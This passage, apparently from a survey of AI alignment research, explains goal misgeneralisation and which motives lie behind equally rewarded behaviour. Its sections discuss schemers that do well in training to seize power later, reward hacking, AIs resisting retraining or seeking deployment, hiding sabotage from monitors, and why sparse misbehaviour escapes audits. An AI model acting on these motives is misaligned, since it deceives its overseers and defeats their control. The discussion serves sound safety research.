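Suppose α = 0.001 and a policy that pursues the proxy loses 1 unit of reward on each distinguishing level. Its average loss is then 0.001 per level. If returns vary between levels with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average over a batch of 256 levels has a standard error of about 0.019, nearly twenty times the loss. About 77% of such batches contain no distinguishing level. When one does appear, a mouse that heads straight for the corner may never reach the cheese, in which case policy gradient has no success to reinforce.

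Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that training may stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. If α is at most ε, one of those policies pursues the proxy goal everywhere. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) has a related lemma for goals that have exactly the same optimal policies in every training situation. Both results show only that training could return a policy with the wrong goal. Whether it does depends on the biases described above.

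The free-energy formula roughly estimates how much experience might overcome a bias towards a simpler proxy. If the true goal's λ is 200 higher than the proxy's, about the gap in Elliott and colleagues' experiment, and the proxy scores 1 unit lower on each distinguishing level, the posterior switches to the true goal after about 20,000 episodes at α = 0.1, 250,000 at α = 0.01 and 3 million at α = 0.001.

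### Choosing levels by regret

Minimax-regret training deals with rare conflicts by changing which levels the agent practises on. An adversary searches for the mix of levels that maximises the policy's regret, and training adjusts the policy to minimise that maximum. In the example, the adversary would choose only distinguishing levels, which raises the proxy policy's loss from 0.001 to 1. A policy that takes the best route to the cheese has zero regret on every level.

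Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best achievable return on any mix of the available levels. With ε = 0.01, the proxy policy in the example could result from ordinary training but not from minimax-regret training.

Their experiments compare three methods. Domain randomisation, the ordinary approach, draws levels from a fixed mix. Prioritised level replay stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on those. ACCEL does the same but also randomly edits stored levels to produce similar ones. In the main experiments, these edits could make variants of a distinguishing level but could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one.

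They tested α from 0.00001 to 0.1, as well as 0 and 1, and then evaluated the policies on distinguishing levels.

| Environment | True goal | Proxy goal | α needed with domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | reach the cheese | reach the corner | about 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | about 1% |
| Keys and chests | open chests | collect keys | about 10% |

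With smaller shares, policies trained with domain randomisation kept their skills and did well on non-distinguishing levels, but they pursued the proxy on distinguishing levels. These thresholds are mostly higher than the 2% that made a large difference in CoinRun, so no single share is safe for every task. In the corner maze, domain randomisation still failed at α = 0.01 after about 1.6 million levels, several times the 250,000 episodes in the Bayesian estimate. The comparison is loose because the value of λ came from a different network, but it gives no reason to expect gradient training to switch as soon as the posterior does.

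All the regret-based methods learned the true goal in the corner maze at α = 0.01, and some did so at lower shares. The best combination, ACCEL with regret calculated exactly, was robust in all three environments at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000. On the dish task, ordinary training with domain randomisation gradually overcame the proxy at α = 0.001 when it continued beyond the usual 200 million steps. At lower shares, it did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

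The adversary has to maximise regret rather than minimise reward. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues had it minimise reward in the corner maze, for most values of α the mouse could not reach the cheese in about 80% of the stored levels. Every policy scores zero on such a level, so the agent learns nothing from it. The level's regret is also zero, so an adversary that maximises regret gains nothing by choosing it.

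### Where minimax-regret training fails

The method cannot help if no distinguishing level can arise. At α = 0, if edits never separate the cheese from the corner, the adversary cannot find a level where the proxy policy has regret. When edits could put the cheese anywhere, ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralisation even at α = 0. The designer does not need to know what the proxy is, but the level generator must be able to produce levels where the proxy fails.

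Poor estimates of regret also undermine the method. Calculating regret exactly requires knowing the best achievable return, which is unknown in most real tasks. The practical estimator uses the highest return the agent has obtained on that level. Suppose the best possible return is 3, but the agent has never done better than 1 and now averages 1. The estimated regret is 0 instead of 2, so the adversary passes over a level the agent still needs to train on. In keys and chests, where the agent rarely gets good returns on distinguishing levels by chance, ACCEL with this estimator did worse than domain randomisation.

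Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is reliable on distinguishing levels. This is easy to ensure when the reward depends on whether a mouse has reached some cheese. It is harder when people or another model must judge the behaviour, because their criteria may not cover cases where two goals conflict.

In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) tried to add the missing information through the reward instead. They showed GPT-4 examples of a mouse's behaviour in the maze, and in 80% of queries it pointed out that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable. They then ran the mouse in mazes with the cheese in random places, had GPT-4 compare pairs of attempts, and trained a reward model on its preferences. The mouse finished training in the original mazes with this reward. It generalised better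 than an ordinarily trained mouse for seven of the ten reported sizes of cheese region. Generalisation did not improve when the cheese was always in the same corner, probably because going to the corner and going to the cheese are the same behaviour in those mazes, whatever the reward model has learned.

### Rules or profit in a language model

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) sets up a similar tie for language models. The model is a dispatcher in an invented world who assigns crews to trading runs. It can choose the cheapest crew or follow the Charter, a set of rules that gives priority to the qualified crews with the least work that year and never mentions cost.

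The researchers first trained two versions of GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents, one on documents about dispatchers who follow the Charter and the other on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then fine-tuned both versions on the same 8,192 examples, in which the two motives led to the same choice. On new cases where the motives conflicted, the first version followed the Charter 90% of the time and the second maximised profit 92% of the time. The earlier training therefore determined how each version generalised from the same fine-tuning data.

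This influence was easy to override. When 164 of the examples, or 2%, favoured profit over the Charter, the Charter-trained model followed the Charter only 13% of the time. The same number of examples favouring the Charter reduced the profit-trained model's rate of choosing profit from 92% to 46%.

In one respect this is what training should do, because the two goals no longer fit the examples equally well. Profit fits all 8,192, while the Charter fits only 98%. Supervised training can also penalise rare exceptions more heavily than an average reward does. A model that gives the profitable answer a probability of 0.001 has a loss of 6.9 on each conflicting example, which adds about 0.14 to the average loss. With a reward of 1 for each correct answer, the same mistakes would lower the average reward by only 0.02. In practice, a few mislabelled examples could undo a much larger effort to teach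 a motive.

Reinforcement learning led to a different result. Baines and colleagues gave a Gemma model the ambiguous assignments and trained it either by imitation or with GRPO. Without written reasoning, the Charter documents changed how often the model followed the Charter by 34% after imitation, but only 8% after GRPO. All the models trained with GRPO in this way favoured profit by a small majority. This may be because comparing prices takes fewer steps than applying the Charter, so a model that works out its own answers is right more often when it compares prices. Baines and colleagues did not test this explanation, which would resemble the advantage of easy reasoning paths in Bu and colleagues' simulation.

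When the model reasoned before answering, the Charter documents made a moderate difference before GRPO and a slightly smaller one afterwards. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* similarly found that training on documents about misaligned AI made the model less aligned in closely related situations, but that the effect tended to disappear after training for reasoning. Baines and colleagues used one random seed for most conditions and relied mainly on one fictional task, so the direction of their results is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

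### An internal goal or a pattern of behaviour

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by a policy's behaviour, so their experiments do not establish that the network represents a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. A policy that goes right and avoids obstacles could be little more than a set of reflexes. The maze experiment is better evidence of something like a goal, because the mouse reached the same corner in mazes it had not seen before, and a route to a corner often has to lead away from it first. But the network could have learned a general method for reaching that corner without having a separate goal that could be changed while the method stayed the same.

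They also propose a formal test that compares how probable a path is if the policy is pursuing some goal with how probable it is if the policy is following a fixed table of responses. On a simple grid, the test gave a probability of over 99.9% that paths to the wrong place were goal-directed, compared with 7% for paths from a policy that had lost its way. But the researchers scripted these paths rather than taking them from trained networks. The result also depends on which goals and tables the test considers, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. Even a high probability shows only that a goal summarises the behaviour well, and the network may not contain one.

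The language-model results make a single internal goal look less likely, at least in the dispatcher task. A model that had adopted "follow the Charter" as its goal should apply every clause it has learned. Baines and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GLM-4.5-Air on examples that always followed the Charter but used only five of its seven clauses. The model then followed those five almost perfectly. It followed the other two 53% of the time if it had read the Charter documents and 19% if it had not. Even with the documents, it behaved more as if it had learned separate rules than one general commitment. However, it may have remembered the two missing clauses poorly, which would produce the same result.

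What a model says about its motives is not a reliable guide to which goal it learned. The versions that followed the Charter 90% and 13% of the time endorsed it at roughly equal rates in conversation. The Gemma model sometimes quoted the Charter word for word in its written reasoning, then chose the cheapest crew. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

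The researchers also raised the cost of the crew that the Charter required and recorded how often the model still chose it. After fine-tuning on only ambiguous examples, the Charter-trained model's choices hardly changed as the cost rose. After fine-tuning with 2% of examples favouring profit, it followed the Charter less and less as the cost rose. This decline looks more like a trade-off between two considerations than the replacement of one goal by another, but the model could have had other motives, such as choosing whatever it expected a grader to reward.

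## Which motives could lie behind the same rewarded behaviour

An AI that wants a high score behaves in training like one that wants to do the task well, as long as doing the task well is the best way to score. So does an AI that wants something unrelated and expects to get it only if it does well in training. After training, these motives could lead to very different behaviour, and researchers disagree about which of them are likely to result from training.

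### The behavioural selection model

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model to approach this question. Its basic unit is the cognitive pattern, which is any computation inside an AI that influences the AI's actions. Training strengthens some patterns and weakens others according to the results of the actions they produce. The patterns most likely to control the deployed system are therefore those that caused their own selection through the actions they produced in training.

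A causal graph shows how different motives can lead to the same rewarded behaviour. For an AI learning to write software, a simplified graph is a single chain. The AI writes some code, the code passes its tests, and a grader returns a high reward. The training update then strengthens the patterns that produced the code, and those patterns influence the AI that the developer deploys, which has further effects, such as access to money or computers. The patterns that produced the code could have been aimed at any link in this chain.

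Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026) describes three families of motive that can each produce the behaviour training selects most strongly. Fitness-seekers want influence over the deployed system for its own sake, or something that comes shortly before it in the causal chain, such as reward. Schemers want something that comes later in the chain, such as long-term power, and do well in training to get it. Kludges are mixtures of narrower motives from earlier in the chain, such as passing tests and pleasing the user, which together happen to produce the same behaviour.

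All three families also exploit flaws in the reward. Suppose the AI can get more reward by writing code that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers than by solving the problem. A fitness-seeker does this for the reward, a schemer to avoid losing influence, and a kludge because training has reinforced the habit. An AI that only wanted to solve the problem would score lower, so it would not be among the policies with equal reward. Inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts ask the model to exploit such flaws, can narrow this gap in reward, because an obedient model then exploits them too.

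### Different ways of wanting to be selected

Redwood Research distinguishes a fitness-seeker that wants reward for the whole episode from one that wants a high return on its current action. An action's return counts only the rewards from that step onwards, and policy-gradient methods reinforce the action in proportion to it. Language-model training often gives a single reward at the end of the episode. Without discounting, every action then has the same return, and the two motives lead to the same behaviour. They can lead to different behaviour if an overseer scores each step separately. The difference could matter for safety, because an AI that cares only about its current action could hardly seize power with that action alone, and would have to cooperate with itself across successive actions.

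A third kind of fitness-seeker wants influence over the deployed system and will give up reward to get it. Quirks of the update rule can favour this motive. For example, because PPO clips its updates, increasing the return beyond some point adds no reinforcement. A gamble with a 1% chance of a return of 100, and otherwise nothing, has an expected return of 1, compared with 0.9 for a safe action. But if any return above 1 counts as 1, the gamble counts for only 0.01 on average. An AI that wanted the highest expected return would choose the gamble, and training would reinforce it less than an AI that chose the safe action.

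### What decides between motives when behaviour ties

Selection on behaviour cannot distinguish between motives that produce identical behaviour. Redwood Research calls the other properties that affect which motive emerges "implicit priors". One of these is how broadly a motive applies. A single goal that applies everywhere gets reinforcement in every environment, while each part of a kludge, or patchwork of narrower motives, gets it only where that part is useful. This counts in favour of fitness-seekers, which pursue reward or selection itself, and schemers, which pursue it as a means to long-term goals.

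Motives also differ in how much reasoning they need. A schemer has to conclude that doing well in training serves its long-term goal, and be ready to stop when it no longer does. Training never uses that readiness, so it might disappear, leaving an AI that still seeks selection but no longer as a means to a long-term goal. This is plausible but not inevitable. Weights that don't affect the output receive no gradient, so something else has to change them, such as a penalty on large weights or new learning that overwrites them.

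Which motive training favours also depends on the update rule and the starting model. If an AI writes out its reasoning before it acts, two motives can appear as different texts that lead to the same action and reward, like the left and right turns at the junction. Exact softmax policy gradient would then favour whichever kind of reasoning was more common at the start, while natural policy gradient would preserve the initial ratio between the two kinds.

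According to a later clarification, the behavioural selection model leaves out reflection, which might be the main cause of an AI's motives. It also leaves out anything like human culture, through which AIs with better memory and communication could pass motives to one another after deployment. Redwood Research expects reflection to favour long-term goals, even ones that start out weak, because an AI that wants reward only on its current task has little reason to preserve that motive for the future. "Maximise reward" may also stop being a useful guide for an AI with complete control over its own reward.

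### The counting argument for schemers

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on the case for expecting schemers, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two ways a property such as simplicity might affect the outcome of training. It might contribute to reward, for example if a simpler goal frees some of the network's weights for doing the task. Or training might favour it as an extra criterion even when rewards are equal. Only the second is an implicit bias in the strict sense, because in the first case the rewards were never exactly equal.

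*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form of a counting argument: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, one should expect an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. Carlsmith's example is an AI that earns reward by collecting gold coins. To score well without scheming, it has to want something fairly specific, such as coins in the current episode, something that closely accompanies them, or reward itself. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness over all of time. Any of these goals gives it a reason to collect coins now, provided that doing well in training helps it pursue the goal later. On this argument, more possible schemers than non-schemers score well, so training will probably produce a schemer, other things being equal.

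Carlsmith accepts that there are more possible schemers than non-schemers but doubts that this makes training likely to produce one. That would follow if training were equally likely to produce each individual model, but he sees no good reason to assume so. Training may favour some kinds of model over others, just as a person who prefers Mexican food will usually go to a Mexican restaurant even in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one.

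A large numerical advantage for scheming goals might also be easy to overcome. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every non-scheming goal, and each step of gradient descent at least halves the number of goals remaining. Selecting a non-schemer then takes only about 100 extra steps, which is very few in a large training run. But those steps have to distinguish schemers from non-schemers, and if both earn exactly the same reward, that requires a criterion other than reward.

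Carlsmith therefore gives more weight to a looser version, which he calls the hazy counting argument and describes as unprincipled and informal. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone gives a good reason why training would avoid it.

### The same argument applied to overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that a similar counting argument would predict that neural networks never generalise. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems and generalised to new ones. With 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, the number of functions that fit all 992 training problems has more than 430 million digits, and almost all of those functions give wrong answers to the other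 problems.

Networks can represent the bad solutions, so an inability to do so can't be the explanation either. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which researchers trained networks to do well on the training data and badly on other data. These networks reached nearly perfect training accuracy but less than 53% test accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. An ordinarily trained network of the same kind reached 98.5% test accuracy, even though many of the bad solutions lay close to it in weight space.

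They trace the error to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome unless there is a reason to favour one. The probabilities depend on how one divides up the outcomes. If the only outcomes are "scheming" and "not scheming", each gets one half. If every possible long-term goal is a separate outcome, scheming gets nearly all the probability.

The main reply is that a count has to weight each possibility by how likely it is. The addition example treats all functions as equally likely, but many more settings of a network's parameters implement simple functions than complicated ones. A weighted count can therefore predict that networks generalise. In the discussion below the essay, Steven Byrnes argues that counting and simplicity are two ways of making the same point. A specification that leaves the goal open is shorter than one that includes a particular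 goal, and chance can then determine the goal.

This keeps the structure of the argument but makes it much weaker, since the conclusion now depends on how the goals are weighted rather than how many there are. Another commenter points out that counting lottery tickets works only because every ticket has the same chance of winning. Langosco and colleagues' coin experiment raises a similar difficulty. Many strange policies fitted the training levels even after the researchers moved a few of the coins, but the agent mostly learned to go to the coin.

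Byrnes answers that CoinRun agents could not scheme. Almost any goal is compatible with good performance in training for an AI that understands its situation and can plan, but not for a simple game-playing policy. He agrees that the counting argument provides negligible evidence if this kind of scheming is unrealistic for other reasons.

### A million goals against one

Many goals can together have very little prior probability. Suppose that every extra bit needed to describe a motive halves its prior probability. Describing an AI that wants reward takes 12 bits beyond what every capable model needs. Describing a schemer takes c bits for its extra reasoning and another 20 bits to pick out one of 2²⁰ (about a million) long-term goals.

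| Bits for extra reasoning (c) | Each schemer | All schemers together | Reward-seeker | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2⁻²⁵ | 2⁻⁵ | 2⁻¹² | 128 to 1 for schemers |
| 12 | 2⁻³² | 2⁻¹² | 2⁻¹² | even |
| 15 | 2⁻³⁵ | 2⁻¹⁵ | 2⁻¹² | 8 to 1 for the reward-seeker |

In the last row, schemers outnumber the reward-seeker by a million to one but are much less likely as a group. The number of possible goals doesn't change the group's total probability, because more goals means more schemers but makes each one proportionally less likely. With about a billion possible goals, it would take 30 bits to pick one, and the total for all schemers would still be 2⁻ᶜ. Which motive is more likely therefore depends on whether the schemers' extra reasoning takes more bits to specify than the reward-seeker's particular goal.

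The example leaves out kludges, which could outnumber even schemers because narrow motives can combine in many ways. Nobody knows the real values for a large network. The experiments on solution volume also showed that training does not always reach solutions in proportion to their prior probability.

### How much a simpler goal could save

A wider range of goals could lead a model to scheme, so the simplest of them may be simpler than the goal a non-schemer needs. Carlsmith thinks this advantage is tiny. He supposes that a model with a trillion weights uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million weights, or a millionth of the model.

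Even that overstates the saving from a simpler goal, because a capable schemer must also understand honesty and reward. Making either one the model's goal requires only enough extra information to point its motives at a concept it already has. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, 50 bits are enough to identify any of them. At one weight per bit, a simpler goal would save about 50 weights in a model with a trillion weights.

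How much this matters depends on whether simplicity contributes to reward or acts as an extra criterion, a distinction Carlsmith draws. Fifty spare weights could hardly improve a large model's performance, so the contribution to reward is negligible. But if each bit halves a motive's prior probability, as in the calculation above, 50 bits change the odds by a factor of about 10¹⁵. Simplicity could therefore still matter as an extra criterion, even when it saves so few weights.

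If training strongly favoured simple goals, and "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest possible long-term goal, then training an AI to get gold coins should produce one whose goal is to maximise hydrogen, even if hydrogen never mattered in training. Carlsmith, who gives this example, doubts that this would happen, partly because the argument ignores the path that training takes. Concepts that matter during training may be easier to turn into goals, but that would favour the intended goal and the pursuit of reward as well as scheming goals.

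Belrose and Pope parody this argument too. In their parody, a network that gives the same answer to every question outside its training set behaves more simply on those questions than one that answers correctly, so a preference for simplicity should produce the network that repeats one answer. The parody shows that the simplicity of one part of a network's behaviour is a poor guide to the simplicity of the whole network. For example, a network that can compute any sum may be simpler than one that stores the training answers and gives a constant answer to everything else.

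### The cost of extra reasoning

The main argument against expecting schemers is that they have to do extra reasoning, most of which an AI that simply wants reward can skip. According to Carlsmith, a schemer has to work out that performing well in training serves its goal, and then keep checking whether the time has come to escape or seize power. This checking could be difficult if developers set traps and monitor the AI closely. If the schemer also tries to sabotage its developers' work in the meantime, it has to hide that too.

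Carlsmith considers a network that can perform up to 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If deciding to do well in training takes ten steps, it uses 0.1% of the available sequence. He compares this with the 0.0001% of weights that a simpler goal would save on his more generous estimate, and concludes that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning probably outweighs the benefit of the simpler goal.

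The comparison is rough, as he acknowledges, because a given percentage of computing steps may affect reward differently from the same percentage of weights. The network may also do the extra reasoning in parallel with the task, or store the conclusion instead of deriving it each time. But storing the conclusion could undermine the scheming, because once "do well in training" drives behaviour directly, the network can do well without the goal that first led to that conclusion.

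A related argument favours kludges. Carlsmith compares two people who spend a million years stacking bricks, one because he loves it and the other because he will be paid at the end and can use the money to make paperclips. The first may be the better worker because his tastes and habits all concern bricks. Likewise, an AI whose motives are closely tied to its task might do the task better than one that has to reason from a distant goal to the task. Carlsmith finds this idea interesting but gives it little weight.

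Training may not be sensitive enough for any of these differences to matter. If losing 0.1% of the computation lowers reward by 0.001 units, the noise in a single batch can easily hide the difference, as in the earlier maze calculation. A consistent difference can still add up over many updates, but stopping training early or giving the model more room to reason could easily have a larger effect. Carlsmith concludes that none of the arguments about final models is very strong, and that the hazy counting argument mainly supports agnosticism.

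Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at 0.1% or less. Refuting the counting argument would not by itself justify such a low figure, since without a principle of indifference there is no default probability. They also offer some evidence against scheming. Deep networks behave somewhat like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of reasoning hard to implement. Networks also tend to learn functions whose outputs change gradually, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly when it detects an opportunity. The first point is weaker for models that reason in writing, because they can spread a long chain of reasoning over many tokens.

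### Frogs, flies and black dots

Belrose and Pope also question whether an AI has a goal apart from its behaviour. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's example of a frog that snaps at flies. If nearly every small black dot around the frog is a fly, natural selection cannot favour a frog that aims at flies over one that aims at black dots. Fodor saw this as a problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope reply that the frog has no precise goal inside it. They see goals as a way of describing patterns of behaviour, so they think it makes little sense to ask which goal training placed in an AI before asking how the AI behaves.

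This undermines any count of possible goals that treats each one as a separate setting inside the AI, but it doesn't settle what the AI will do in new situations, which Belrose and Pope accept is still an open question. The frog will either snap at a black pellet or not. Similarly, two AIs that behave alike in training can differ in whether they take control of their own reward when they get the chance, even if neither has anything that deserves to be called a goal.

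### Whether reward becomes something an AI wants

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner questions whether training would produce reward optimisers, which he defines as agents that reliably prefer getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. His argument concerns policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which do not plan with a model of the environment.

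In these methods, reward is a signal that changes the network, and the network need not represent it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The update strengthens whatever led the robot to do so, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. If the robot was not thinking about the button, the update has no thought about the button to strengthen. The robot may later learn what the button does, but that does not make the robot want to press it. A robot that cares about collecting rubbish has a reason not to press the button, because doing so could change the robot so that it stopped collecting rubbish.

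Turner argues that training selects for high reward no more strongly than for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects equally for reaching red objects. Evolution similarly selected for reproductive success without producing humans who care only about that.

This answer works when the policies earn exactly equal reward. In practice, rewards are imperfect, so completing the task and earning reward sometimes require different actions. A capable AI that considers what the grader will reward can then outscore one that just tries to do the task. These differences occur throughout ordinary training, so they don't depend on an accident with a reward button. But an AI can also learn to exploit each particular flaw without wanting reward in general, as a kludge does, so imperfect rewards rule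 out some honest motives but leave motives other than reward-seeking possible.

The training algorithm also affects which motive a policy learns. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024) reports the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The clearest case is an agent that predicts the reward of each plan and picks the plan with the highest. Turner himself allows that varied training might reinforce thoughts about reward, because such thoughts help on every task while each specialised skill helps on only a few.

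### A toy model of reward-seeking

A mathematical toy model from March 2026 makes this last possibility precise. It divides an AI's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about how to get reward and those that do not. If p is the probability of the first kind, s is its average reward and r is the average reward of the second kind, the expected reward is

p × s + (1 − p) × r.

Training can increase the total by changing how often the AI reasons about reward or by improving either skill. Each of these three quantities changes at its own rate, and progress in one environment can carry over to others.

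In a single environment, reward-seeking can fail to spread even if it works better than the ordinary skill at first. Training increases p, how often the AI uses reward-seeking, at a rate proportional to p(1 − p)(s − r), where s and r are the average rewards from reward-seeking and from the ordinary skill. This rate is tiny when reward-seeking is rare. Meanwhile, the AI practises the ordinary skill in nearly every attempt, so r may catch up with s before reward-seeking becomes noticeably more common.

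Adding environments can change the result. Suppose the habit of reasoning about reward transfers fully between environments, but ordinary skills do not transfer at all. With N environments, the habit grows N times as fast, while each ordinary skill still improves through training in only one.

A simplified calculation holds s at 0.8, starts r at 0.2 and gives p and r the same learning rate. While p is small, 1/p falls at a rate of about N(s − r). By the time r reaches 0.8, 1/p will have fallen by about 3.9N, so reward-seeking takes over if 3.9N is larger than the starting value of 1/p. Takeover requires about 260 environments if one attempt in 1,000 initially involves reasoning about reward, and about 2,600 if one in 10,000 does. Once reward-seeking dominates, the AI rarely practises its ordinary skills, so they stop catching up.

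In the full toy model too, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before it wins. Reward-seeking also increased with diversity in simulations with up to 10,000 environments, which differed in their starting skills and in how much they had in common. This held when reward-seeking had an initial advantage on average and carried over at least as well as ordinary skills. The simulations rescaled the distances between environments to keep the thresholds within a manageable range, so the trends are more meaningful than the exact numbers.

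The toy model's results depend heavily on its assumptions. It treats reward-seeking as either present or absent, adds up the effects of different environments, and lets the two skills improve independently. In reality, a reward-seeking AI also needs ordinary skills to earn reward, so improving those skills should help reward-seeking as well and make it more likely to win. The toy model also ignores the time that reasoning about reward takes away from the task. Some ordinary skills, such as arithmetic, carry over widely too. Experiments on small language models could measure these quantities and test the equations' predictions, but so far the scaling results describe the toy model and not real training.

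### Experiments that could separate the motives

Reward hacking does not reveal which motive an AI has, because AIs with motives from any of the three families do it in training. Redwood Research sees signs of something like reward-seeking in some current models, and the work behind the toy model cites cases where such reasoning emerged even though nobody designed the training to produce it. This makes reward-seeking a realistic hypothesis, but it does not establish that reward was those models' ultimate goal, since a schemer would reason about reward too. The dispatcher experiment by Baines and colleagues also showed that a model can write out one set of reasons and act on another.

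That experiment separated two motives, following rules and making a profit, by giving the model cases where the two conflicted. Separating a reward-seeker from a schemer requires a conflict between reward now and influence later. Redwood Research proposes a test in which developers truthfully offer an AI full control over its own weights and training in an isolated computer system. An AI that cares only about its current reward should set that reward to the maximum, even if it knows the developers may then decide not to deploy it. An influence-seeker or a schemer should decline. A kludge's response is harder to predict, because the offer may not resemble anything that shaped its motives.

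Redwood Research reports no results from such tests. One weakness is that even a reward-seeker has a reason to decline if it suspects that the developers will interrupt it and train the behaviour away. The tests also cannot distinguish an influence-seeker from a schemer, since both protect their chances of deployment. They differ mainly in how far ahead they look, which may not show until the AI has an opportunity to gain lasting power.

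Using the test to choose models would change how common each motive is among the models kept. Suppose that, of 100 trained models, 60 want reward, 10 want influence, 5 are schemers and 25 have harmless mixtures of motives. If the test catches 90% of the reward-seekers and none of the others, discarding the models it catches leaves 46. The harmless share rises from 25% to 54%, and the combined share of influence-seekers and schemers rises from 15% to 33%. Training the 54 models that failed until they pass is riskier than discarding them, because some may learn only to distrust the offer or to want deployment more than reward.

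## How to detect differences that the reward does not show

To tell equally rewarded policies apart, an auditor has to observe something other than the training reward. The simplest approach is to watch what the policies do in more situations. How much this can guarantee depends on how rarely the policies differ and on whether the tests resemble later use.

### What behavioural tests can guarantee

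Suppose an auditor tests a policy in n situations drawn at random from those it will meet in use, and the policy behaves well in all of them. If it misbehaves in a share p of situations, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3,000 clean tests rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. A policy that fails once in 10,000 situations would still pass all 3,000 tests about 74% of the time. If it handled a million requests a day, it would fail about 100 times a day.

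Auditors can also choose which situations to examine. *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* proves limits on how much this helps. It describes a policy's behaviour by its occupancy measure, which gives each pair of a state s and an action a the weight

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(the policy is in s and takes a at step t),

where the sum runs over all steps t and the factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to one. The expected return is the sum of d(s, a) × r(s, a) over all pairs, divided by 1 − γ. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same return under any reward of this form, but equal return does not imply equal occupancy. On the three-by-three grid, going right twice and then up twice earns the same 0.729 as going up twice and then right twice, although the two routes share no pair of state and action.

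The occupancy measure does not cover what a policy would do in states it never reaches, so two policies that differ only in states neither reaches have the same one. The limits below therefore apply only to differences that appear in ordinary use, however rarely.

### A thousand policies that each differ in one place

In the paper's main example, the environment sends the agent at random into one of M corridors. Every state in a corridor offers two actions, 0 and 1, which have the same effect. Every step earns a reward of 1, so all M candidate policies earn the maximum. Policy i takes action 1 throughout corridor i and action 0 everywhere else. The auditor can pick any state and learn exactly what the policy does there.

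A query in the wrong corridor rules out only one candidate. After n queries in different corridors, the auditor has found the right one with probability n/M. Otherwise M − n candidates remain, and a guess among them adds 1/M to the overall chance of success. The total is

(n + 1)/M.

With M = 1,000, 100 queries identify the policy with probability at most 10.1%, and a 90% chance of success takes at least 899 queries. Changing the order of the queries does not help, because every corridor is equally likely. If yes-or-no features of a situation together determine where a policy deviates, each added feature doubles the number of possible corridors, so 20 features give about a million.

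Real auditors usually see sampled actions, which makes the search longer. Suppose a policy either behaves normally in all M places or behaves slightly differently in one of them. If β is the KL divergence between the normal and abnormal action probabilities, reliable detection takes a number of samples at least proportional to M/β. The paper also writes this as

M/(ρ²Δ²),

where ρ and Δ are numbers between 0 and 1 that together set the strength of the signal. In its example, the policy normally chooses one of two actions with probability 1/2, and in the abnormal place with probability 1/2 + ρΔ. For M = 1,000, ρ = 0.2 and Δ = 0.4, the probability rises from 50% to 58%, and the formula gives about 156,000 samples, up to a constant factor. For ρ = 0.1 and Δ = 0.2, it rises only to 52%, and the formula gives 2.5 million.

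When the signal is strong, the formula underestimates the number of samples needed. The paper applies it to a policy for the video game Breakout that usually takes a different action on one screen out of 1,000, and calculates that 278 samples are needed. But an auditor who had sampled 278 screens would know nothing about the other 722, which could include the one where the action differs.

### When many policies are easy to tell apart

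These limits hold only if the differences are sparse. In each state, at most b of the M candidates may behave differently from the rest, and the chance of success after n queries is then at most (nb + 1)/M. If b is close to M, this limit is about 1 or higher after a single query, so it is uninformative.

For example, an 8-by-8 grid has 3,432 shortest routes between opposite corners, all with equal reward. Half begin with one move and half with the other. The auditor can learn the policy's whole route in 14 queries by querying its action at the start, following that action to the next square and repeating. The table compares grids with the corridor problem at similar numbers of policies.

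| Problem | Equally rewarded policies | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Corridors, 90% success | 256 | 230 |
| Routes on a 6-by-6 grid | 252 | 10 |
| Corridors, 90% success | 1,024 | 921 |
| Routes on a 7-by-7 grid | 924 | 12 |

Real networks can resemble either problem. Two of the ImageNet classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues trained gave different labels to 16% of photographs, so a test on ten photographs would tell them apart about 83% of the time. A model that misbehaves only when its input contains one particular phrase is more like the corridor problem.

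Developers can also reduce the number of candidates before the audit by penalising distance from a reference policy's occupancy measure. The paper proves that a strong enough penalty leaves only policies that behave almost like the reference. On the 6-by-6 grid, a moderate penalty reduced 252 routes to 16, and a stronger one left only the reference route. The method is useful only if the developers already have an optimal policy they trust.

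The corridor result also assumes that the auditor has no idea where to look and cannot inspect the policy's internals. Most practical methods try to remove one of these limitations.
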